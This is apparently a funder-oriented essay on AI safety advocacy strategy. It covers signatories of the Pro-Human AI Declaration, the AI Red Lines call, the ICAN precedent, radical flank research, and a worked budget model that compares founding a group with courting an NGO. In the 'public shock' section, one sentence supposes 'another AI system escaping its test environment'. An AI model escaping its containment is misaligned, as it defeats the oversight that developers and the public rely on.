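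Hardin's announcement names no large humanitarian or environmental NGO. The New Orleans participant list includes nobody from a large environmental group, and its closest link to a large humanitarian one is a youth adviser to Plan International USA, which works on children's rights and development. So the large environmental groups may not have refused. To find out, an advocate could look for each of them on the current list of 313 and ask any that are missing whether they were ever invited.

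The union signatures also need careful reading. The institute at first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, but a later correction to Nguyen's article identified the signatory as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute then published a statement supporting "the spirit of the Principles" and affirming the five headings. It added eight labor policies, such as stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research, but did not mention superintelligence. An advocate can truthfully tell a legislator that the Tech Institute signed a declaration containing the prohibition, but it would be misleading to say that America's largest union federation wants superintelligence banned.

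### What signatories have done since March

Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could press for child safety alone, but that lawmakers would feel much more pressure if other unions, religious organizations and some conservatives joined in. She saw the declaration, a statement of principles, as the start of that effort. The best evidence that it had worked would therefore be signatories from different camps lobbying for the same measure.

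The Future of Life Institute has done a lot of the follow-up itself. It commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The poll measured agreement, not how much each issue mattered to people, and Seismic's earlier survey found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. In September the institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. By early November its list of updates included a visit with Pope Leo XIV.

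Ekō has done more than most signatories to take the declaration to its own supporters. Its *Pro Human Declaration* petition aims for one million signatures. In the appeal, Ekō blames technology billionaires for keeping AI unregulated, and the pledge lists the declaration's five headings without mentioning superintelligence. Another version of the petition says AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out". Both versions link to the declaration's full text, but many people will sign without opening it. If Ekō reaches its target, campaigners could cite a million people who want humans to stay in charge of AI, but they would need better evidence to claim that all of them support the prohibition.

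In *Keep the Future Human*, the G20 Interfaith Forum told its readers about the New Orleans meeting. This took little work, but such communication can prepare a religious network for a larger request.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute returned to its own priorities and helped lead a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. Forty organizations delivered the letter, and the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America had added their names by May 7, after it was delivered, according to Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a dedicated organization, had earlier asked a labor group to sign its own text. Such exchanges build the trust that Van Dyke and Amos describe, even though this letter was about AI in the workplace. Oxfam America's signature also gives advocates a reason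 to contact it, since it is a large humanitarian organization that has already taken a position on AI.

None of these activities is a staffed campaign by a union or church to prohibit superintelligence. The declaration has given the institute many new contacts and a text that both conservatives and progressives can defend. Nine months is a short time for a union to change its priorities, but a funder should expect at least one established signatory to lobby for the superintelligence clause by the end of the second year.

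### The Red Lines call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a narrower text but a wider geographical reach. Staff at two AI policy groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, led the work, and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people supported it at first, and more than 300 now do. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organization.

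Bringing companies in makes sense for a campaign that wants an agreement between the US and China, but it makes it harder to ask for anything that would stop those companies from building their next model. The organizers avoided a dispute with the companies over this by endorsing no specific red line. They gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and left the list to scientists and diplomats. The Pro-Human AI Declaration does name its prohibitions, so a legislator could draft a bill from it much more easily.

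The Red Lines signatories asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with the red lines in operation and robust enforcement. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps civil society use AI, described the plan behind this deadline, which ran through a summit in India and UN talks in Geneva. He said that by the end of 2026 governments could adopt a resolution or ministerial statement to launch negotiations on a binding treaty. Even if that plan had succeeded, governments would have been starting to negotiate on the date by which the signatories wanted working rules.

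Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) expressed doubt at the launch that the US or China would slow down to enact red lines. A year later, the UN human rights chief was still asking governments to agree on red lines. Less than four weeks remain before the original deadline, and an agreement by then is very unlikely.

The deadline was still worth having because it shows how far governments have fallen short. But the deadline will hurt the campaign if January arrives and nobody has decided what to do. The organizers could publish a list of what each government has done and ask the 90 or so signatory organizations to raise it with their own ministers. If only a handful agree, the organizers will know whom to build a smaller coalition around.

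### ICAN, a campaign that established doctors started

An established organization can start a standing coalition. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of national doctors' groups that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007. Its members wanted a new approach after governments failed to agree at a 2005 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they modeled ICAN on the campaign to ban landmines.

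The doctors gave the campaign its own name, ICAN, and invited other organizations to join as partners. A church or humanitarian group could therefore campaign for a nuclear ban without joining a medical federation. ICAN set up a staff team in Geneva, and a steering group of partner organizations oversaw the campaign. In July 2017, ten years after the launch, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

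An established union or medical association could lend its reputation to a new frontier AI campaign without adding its positions on wages or hospital funding to the campaign's demand. Irreplaceable also has the backing of established groups, but its complaint about AI is much broader. The Future of Life Institute also has access to ICAN's experience, since a former head of ICAN is on the New Orleans participant list.

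ICAN is one successful campaign out of many that tried to build international coalitions, so its ten years should not be taken as typical. No country with nuclear weapons has joined its treaty, which is a serious limitation. If 122 governments agreed to a moratorium on frontier AI but the US and China refused, most of the leading developers could carry on. A coalition for a moratorium would therefore have to recruit groups with influence in those two countries, however many partners it had elsewhere.

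### Grants between partners

A grant is the quickest way to get a friendly signatory to commit staff time to AI. But as The Elders' case showed, the work may not become permanent until the group next reviews its strategy, so a funder should find out when that review is due and pay for a post that lasts beyond it.

When a funder pays for a post at an established group, the group should choose the employee and decide what to publish. Otherwise it will look like a hired spokesperson and lose the credibility that made it worth funding. The funder can still protect the original demand by agreeing on a narrow purpose in advance, such as two years of work on independent review before AI training. If the group later decides the demand is wrong, the funder can decline to renew the grant but shouldn't ask the group to change its conclusion.

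### Constituency groups as a third option

A constituency group speaks on AI for one part of the public, such as young people, parents, workers or religious believers. Because it is new, its founder can choose what it demands. It can also claim some of the standing of an established group if people from that part of the public really run it.

The youth group Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, campaigned against deepfakes and signed the Red Lines call. Leicht cites it as a great example of an effective organization and credits it with making substantial progress by pairing its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Legislators can understand at once why young people would care about such laws, and may then listen to the group on catastrophic risk.

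Leicht wants many groups like this, each tied to a narrow issue such as workers' jobs or artists' copyright. A popular cause is less likely to take over a group that was narrow from the start. A scandal in one group would also do less damage to AI safety experts, because the public wouldn't think of the group as part of AI safety. The groups could still support the experts in particular policy fights.

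Humans First fits this description less well. Nguyen calls it a nonpartisan social advocacy organization. One of its senior fellows, Joe Allen, used to report for Steve Bannon's show, which could help the group reach conservatives who would ignore a progressive union. Alex McCoy of Humans First wants a broad alliance. That may attract more people than Encode does, but it would expose the group to the loss of focus that Leicht worries about.

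Both kinds of group can look like fronts. Leicht sees an advantage in groups that outsiders can't identify as mainly about safety, but if AI safety donors fund one, an opponent will call that concealment. Leicht himself warned that officials already trace AI safety money. His proposal works much better for a group that parents or students started because of their own concerns than for one that a donor designed to reach them.

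Allen made a similar point at the New Orleans meeting. "No one is going to engineer a pro-human movement," he said, and he thought money and media couldn't do it either. This is good advice for a donor, though critics could easily turn it against Allen because he was speaking at a private meeting that a wealthy organization had arranged.

A reporter or legislator can check whether a constituency group is genuine by asking whether its leaders come from the people it claims to represent, whether it has ever publicly disagreed with its largest donor, and whether its members would keep meeting if that donor left. A youth group that has worked only on issues its donor cares about, and would close within a month of losing an AI safety grant, will have trouble convincing anyone that it speaks for young people.

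A founder should also check whether existing groups already organize the people they want to reach. The New Orleans participants included the Young People's Alliance, which says it organizes students on 55 campuses in five states, and ParentsTogether, which says it reaches one in three American parents each year. Working with either would probably be faster than building a rival, though the founder would no longer control what the campaign demands. A new group makes more sense when nobody has organized those people on AI, or when the existing groups have all declined to work on loss of control over AI.

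### What radical groups do to their moderate allies

Groups that campaign for the same cause share some of their reputation, even if they have never signed anything together. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group, and the researchers varied how radical the second group was. The moderate group gained support when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less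 radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more. A radical agenda did not have the same effect.

In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside an experiment. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased were more likely to grow more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

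The rise was small, and the researchers had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the protests. A UN climate summit was under way in Egypt at the time, so some people may have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of other climate news. But the pattern matches the experiments, which randomly assigned what people read. Together, these findings make it plausible that a moderate climate group can gain from disruptive protests it had no part in.

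It's less clear that frontier AI campaigns would benefit. If tactics matter more than agendas, a call to ban superintelligence won't by itself make a transparency bill look moderate. PauseAI's lawful rallies probably aren't radical enough to have much of this effect either. Stop AI's civil disobedience comes closer, but too few people may have heard of it for moderate groups to benefit from the contrast.

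Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates if people see the moderates as clearly distinct and can't link them to the radicals. He thinks AI safety groups are very unlikely to achieve that distance, because the same donors may support both moderates and radicals. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lobbies lawmakers and is also PauseAI's largest funder. By contrast, Friends of the Earth had its own reputation and supporters decades before Just Stop Oil existed.

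His reply is more convincing about officials than about the public. Most people who see a protest on television will never look up who funds it, so a moderate AI group might gain a little support among them, but a legislator's staff can find the shared funder in an afternoon. Because AI laws depend heavily on a small number of officials, a donor should not fund disruptive protest in the hope of making the lobbyists it funds look reasonable. Some of the tactics in the experiments were crimes. The attack on Sam Altman's home in April forced even groups with no part in it to defend themselves.

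### Signs that a coalition exists only on paper

Many coalitions exist in name only, because a website can keep displaying members' logos long after they have lost interest. The easiest check is to see which members have acted since the launch. If the convener has issued every press release, paid for every event and met every legislator, the other members are supporters of its campaign rather than partners.

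It's also a bad sign if nobody can say how the coalition would respond to new events. Suppose a government offers to require safety tests if the coalition stops calling for a moratorium. A working coalition knows who would reply, how quickly members would be told and whether a single member could block the deal. A coalition without an agreed procedure will probably let its convener decide, and some members will hear about the decision only from the press.

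Members' own publications are better evidence than the coalition's. With a list as long as the Pro-Human AI Declaration's 313 organizations, an outsider could check a sample. They would first exclude the dedicated organizations, which would have written about superintelligence anyway, then pick 20 of the rest at random and search their websites and newsletters for any mention of it since they signed. If none has mentioned it, the share of these non-dedicated signatories that have is probably below one in seven. The search would take a day or two.

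Money and staff time are harder to see from outside, but a prospective funder can ask the convener about them. The convener should be able to name at least three members that have contributed an employee's time or paid a bill in the past six months. It should also know which members would still lobby for the central demand if the clause they care about most were already law. If it can't name any such members, the funder would do better to offer a grant to one willing signatory than to pay for another conference.

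## Dividing a budget between the routes: a worked example

Suppose a funder has $2 million and a legislature will vote on a frontier AI moratorium in 24 months. The money could pay for a new group of about six people or an attempt to persuade one large NGO to lead a campaign. The inputs below are illustrative guesses that a funder should replace with its own.

### Scoring each route

Score = chance of success × months active before the vote × weight × share of the original demand kept

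Success means a campaign starts, whether or not the moratorium passes. Weight is influence per month relative to the new group, which is set at 1.

| Input | Founding a group | Courting one large NGO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 1 | 0.3 |
| Months before the campaign starts | 6 | 12 |
| Months active before the vote | 18 | 12 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 |
| Share of the demand kept | 0.9 | 0.5 |
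| Score | 16.2 | 9 |

Founding a new group scores much higher than courting the NGO, even though the NGO would have five times the influence. Courting would score 30 if the NGO were certain to join, so it beats founding's 16.2 only if the chance of joining exceeds 16.2 ÷ 30, or 0.54.

The result depends heavily on how long the NGO takes to adopt the issue. If it took 18 months, it would have six months to campaign and could score at most 15, so courting it would score lower than founding a new group even if success were certain. The Elders, who needed about 29 months, would have missed the vote. The result also depends on how much of the demand the NGO keeps. If it kept 0.9, as the new group does, the two routes would tie at a 0.3 chance of successful courting.

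The inputs for founding may be too optimistic. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that new political organizations in Washington need time to build a reputation, recruit trusted senior staff and test their messages. If that took 12 months instead of six, founding would score 10.8, and courting would score higher if its chance of success were above 0.36.

### A public shock or a later vote

A public shock, such as another AI system escaping its test environment, could make the NGO's board much more willing to act. If the chance of the board acting rose to 0.6, courting the NGO would score 18 against 16.2 for founding a new group, reversing the result.

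That lead is narrow. The same shock would probably get the new group more meetings, and if the group's weight rose by just over 11%, founding would be ahead again. The shock also has to come early for courting to lead. If it came in month 6 and the NGO then took a year to adopt the issue, courting would score only 9, even at the higher chance.

A later vote strengthens the case for persuading the NGO, because its slow start takes up a smaller share of the campaign. With 60 months to go, founding a group would score 48.6 and an NGO certain to campaign would score 120, so the threshold would drop to about 0.41. A chance of 0.3 would still be too low. The threshold never falls below 0.36, however distant the vote, because a new group contributes 0.9 points a month and an active NGO contributes 2.5.

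### Splitting the money

The funder could instead spend $1 million on each route. A new group of three people, with a weight of 0.5, would score 8.1. To match founding alone, the $1 million spent on courting would have to add another 8.1, which requires a chance of success of at least 0.27.

If halving the money also halves the chance, to 0.15, the split scores 12.6 and is a poor choice. If the chance stays at 0.3, the split scores 17.1 and is slightly better than founding alone. The chance probably wouldn't fall by half, because $1 million already pays three people for two years, and it's hard to see what six people could do to persuade one NGO that three couldn't. The exception is an NGO that will join only if the funder pays for a large program.

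If $1 million is enough to court one NGO, the funder could spend the second million courting another. Two NGOs, each with a 0.3 chance of joining, would score 18, a little more than the split. But the second candidate is usually less promising than the first, and if the two decide independently, there is a 49% chance that neither joins and the funder has no campaign when the vote comes.

The small group's expertise could also make the NGO more likely to join, but helping the NGO would take time away from the group's own lobbying. If the group spent a third of its time on the NGO, its own score would drop from 8.1 to 5.4, and the NGO's chance of joining would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.39 to make up for the loss. That rise is plausible if the NGO's leaders support a moratorium but worry about answering technical questions. It's much less likely if they object to the demand itself, or fear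 that working with a lobbying group would damage their reputation.

The group also won't exist for the first six months, and the NGO is supposed to decide by month 12. A funder counting on this help should borrow a specialist from an existing dedicated organization at the start.

### What the score leaves out

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the inputs are related. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, warns about this in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*. In its example, extreme warming and the failure of mainstream clean technologies might each have a 50% chance, but the chance of both would be well above 25% because one makes the other more likely.

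The chance of persuading an NGO is probably also related to the share of the demand it keeps, since a vague demand is easier to accept. Suppose the funder can't tell which of two kinds of NGO it is courting. One has a 0.5 chance of joining and would keep 0.2 of the demand, while the other has a 0.1 chance and would keep 0.8. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, but courting now scores 5.4 instead of 9.

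The score can't fall below zero, so it also leaves out harm. Leicht describes a draft US law, the Great American AI Act, that would have made the strictest state rules on frontier AI federal law in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought most of these groups' allies, including unions and child safety groups, would never accept such a trade. If there is a 0.2 chance that the NGO helps as expected and a 0.1 chance that it campaigns equally hard against the funder's preferred bill, courting it scores only 3 once the harm is subtracted.

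A new group can also do harm. If it had a one in ten chance of a scandal that set the cause back as much as a good campaign would advance it, the score for founding would fall to about 13, and courting would need a chance of only 0.43 to match it.

The formula also leaves out whether a law survives after it passes. Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Robust to Risk* that the US repealed about half of its climate policy and funding in 2025. They partly blame climate donors, who had given left-leaning groups at least ten times as much as right-of-center ones. An NGO with members in both parties may therefore be worth more than its score, because it can defend the law after a change of government.

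Finally, other NGOs may follow a gatekeeper, as nine did within a month of Human Rights Watch's report on autonomous weapons. If four organizations joined alongside the NGO, each with the new group's weight and the NGO's share of the demand, their combined weight would be 9. Courting would then tie with founding at the original chance of 0.3. The prospect of followers is the best reason to court a large NGO despite a low score, but the funder should be able to name the likely ones.

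### Published estimates for AI advocacy

Few people have tried to calculate what AI advocacy achieves per dollar. According to Dickens (2025) in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, this is because anyone who tried would have to make up uncertain inputs that readers would disagree about, and different inputs would give radically different results. Dickens still thought people should attempt more of these estimates.

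In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour of ControlAI estimated that their organization had about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They acknowledged that these figures came mostly from gut feeling. In the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one of the three explained that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. That isn't much of a check, because they run the same organization and draw on the same experience.

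They had considered six barriers, including whether ControlAI could keep a good internal culture while growing quickly and whether the ban would become a top-ten issue in the US and two or three other major countries. For a 10% chance of passing all six, ControlAI would need about a 68% chance of passing each barrier, given that it had passed the earlier ones. At 50% each, the overall chance would be 1.6%, and at 82% it would be 30%. One reader reasonably asked why the higher estimate was 30% and not 3% or 0.003%. Another wanted to see whether ControlAI's past forecasts of its own costs and results had been accurate.

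The funder in this example can't find the value of $1 million a year by dividing ControlAI's estimate by 50. Miotti and colleagues regard $50 million as roughly the amount needed to have a real chance, though they say the figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

*Writing your representatives* covers a narrower question and estimates that about 19,000 messages to Congress give a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote. Its model multiplies several factors, including an adjustment for the larger number of messages that Congress receives. At its usual response rate, ControlAI would need to send more than five appeals to its whole email list to produce 19,000 messages, even if every subscriber lived in the US. The model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, so a million messages wouldn't guarantee a win.

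Donors have also modeled elections. *Epistemic Spot Check* examines Eric Neyman's estimate of how donations would change the chance that Alex Bores, author of New York's RAISE Act, would win a seat in Congress. According to Leicht, Bores lost the primary despite $19 million in support. One loss doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because donations can improve a candidate's chances without producing a win. But Leicht points out that political spending on one side of the AI debate attracts spending on the other. The scores in this example don't include this effect, and a large, visible new group would probably provoke more opposition than a new position at an established NGO.

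Other donors rely on judgment. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organizations in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* and concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. In *Where I am donating in 2025*, Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because political advocacy was harder to evaluate than protests. Funders should be careful with that reasoning, since work that is easier to evaluate isn't necessarily more useful.

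### Published estimates for climate advocacy

Climate funders have an advantage because they can measure emissions. Stein and Huynh (2021), in *Fighting Climate Change with Progressive Activism in the US*, estimated what activists achieve by changing the odds that Congress passes a bill. They considered an ambitious Democratic bill that would cut emissions by 3,200 million tons by 2030 and a modest bipartisan one that would cut 160 million. In their realistic case, activism raised the first bill's chance of passing by five percentage points and the second's by one. Using the revenue of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, as the cost of activism, they estimated that it cost $0.15 per ton of emissions avoided.

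The five-point figure came from their research and interviews with experts, and the result depends heavily on it. With half a point instead, the cost rises to $1.23 per ton. In the most optimistic case, the cost is $0.07 per ton. In the most pessimistic case, which they thought very unlikely, activism makes the bipartisan bill less likely and increases emissions.

The Clean Air Task Force, a US nonprofit, influences policy from the inside. Stein and Huynh cite a Founders Pledge estimate that its work costs $0.29 per ton (range $0.03 to $5.50). Founders Pledge estimated that its work on a tax credit for carbon capture cost $0.11 per ton, but a commenter on *Climate recommendations in EA* argued that the same work probably increases emissions.

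Founders Pledge accepts an even wider range for advocacy in general, from $0.001 to $10 per ton, a factor of 10,000. It argues that a donor mainly needs to know which option is better. For example, we can be confident that motorcycles are more dangerous than cars without knowing anyone's exact risk of dying on one.

This only partly works for the present choice. If the legislature is hostile to any moratorium, both routes suffer and the comparison may not change. But the NGO's chance, timing, weight and share of the demand affect only courting. Suppose the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the active months from 6 to 18, the weight from 2 to 10 and the share from 0.2 to 0.8. Courting would then score anywhere from 0.24 to 86.4, which could be below or above founding's 16.2. The formula can't settle the choice with inputs this uncertain, but the funder can use it to decide which facts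 to find out first.

### Reviews at 6, 12 and 18 months

For these inputs, splitting the budget is a sensible way to start because it gives the funder time to find out whether the NGO is serious. The funder should release the money for courting the NGO in four payments of $250,000, one every six months, and promise the new group several months' notice of any cut. It should also keep its paperwork light enough to move quickly. When a major funder of energy policy closed its program in March 2025, Founders Pledge put $3.5 million into a replacement in less than a month, according to its *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025). Founders Pledge had also held back some larger grants while the new US administration was cutting agencies.

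| Month | New group | Established NGO | Result that should move money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has staff and is briefing legislators | Someone inside is preparing a proposal, with a date for the decision | No date by about month 12: give the remaining $750,000 to the new group |
| 12 | Legislators it briefed have publicly backed the demand | Has approved a campaign, a staff post and a written demand | Refusal: give the remaining $500,000 to the new group. Approval with the demand intact: consider moving money to the NGO |
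| 18 | Can name legislators who will vote for the text | Its own staff are lobbying for the demand | The NGO has dropped the demand: give the last $250,000 to the new group |

At each review, the funder should also update the four inputs and write down how sure it is of each. In *Clean Air Task Force*, the climate charity evaluator Giving Green provides a useful model by rating its certainty about each important assumption as low, medium or high. For instance, it was highly certain that the Task Force's work made policies supporting a new kind of geothermal energy more likely, but only moderately certain that research support would make the technology commercially viable.

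The 12-month review is the most important. If the NGO has asked for more time and expects to decide at month 18, it would have six months left to campaign, and is worth courting further only if its chance of joining is above 0.36. This assumes that the new group can use extra money immediately. If the group would need three months to hire, the threshold falls to 0.27.

Approval is a reason to move money from the new group to the NGO only if the NGO can use it. The half-sized group contributes 0.45 points a month, and an active NGO contributes 2.5. Moving the group's money therefore makes sense if it would make the NGO's campaign at least 18% more effective, for example by paying for its first full-time lobbyist on AI. If the NGO already has enough staff, the funder should leave the money with the new group.

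The funder should count only results that include the original demand. ControlAI, for example, counts a legislator's public declaration only if it mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence and follows a briefing from its staff. It had recorded 21 in the UK by the time of its appeal. If the new group has had many meetings but no such declarations by month 12, and the NGO has approved a strong demand, the funder should give the group notice and offer the NGO the group's last six months of funding.

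By month 18 it's usually too late to start trying to persuade a different NGO. But if the legislature postpones the vote by a year or more, the funder should recalculate the scores from the new date before spending the last payment.
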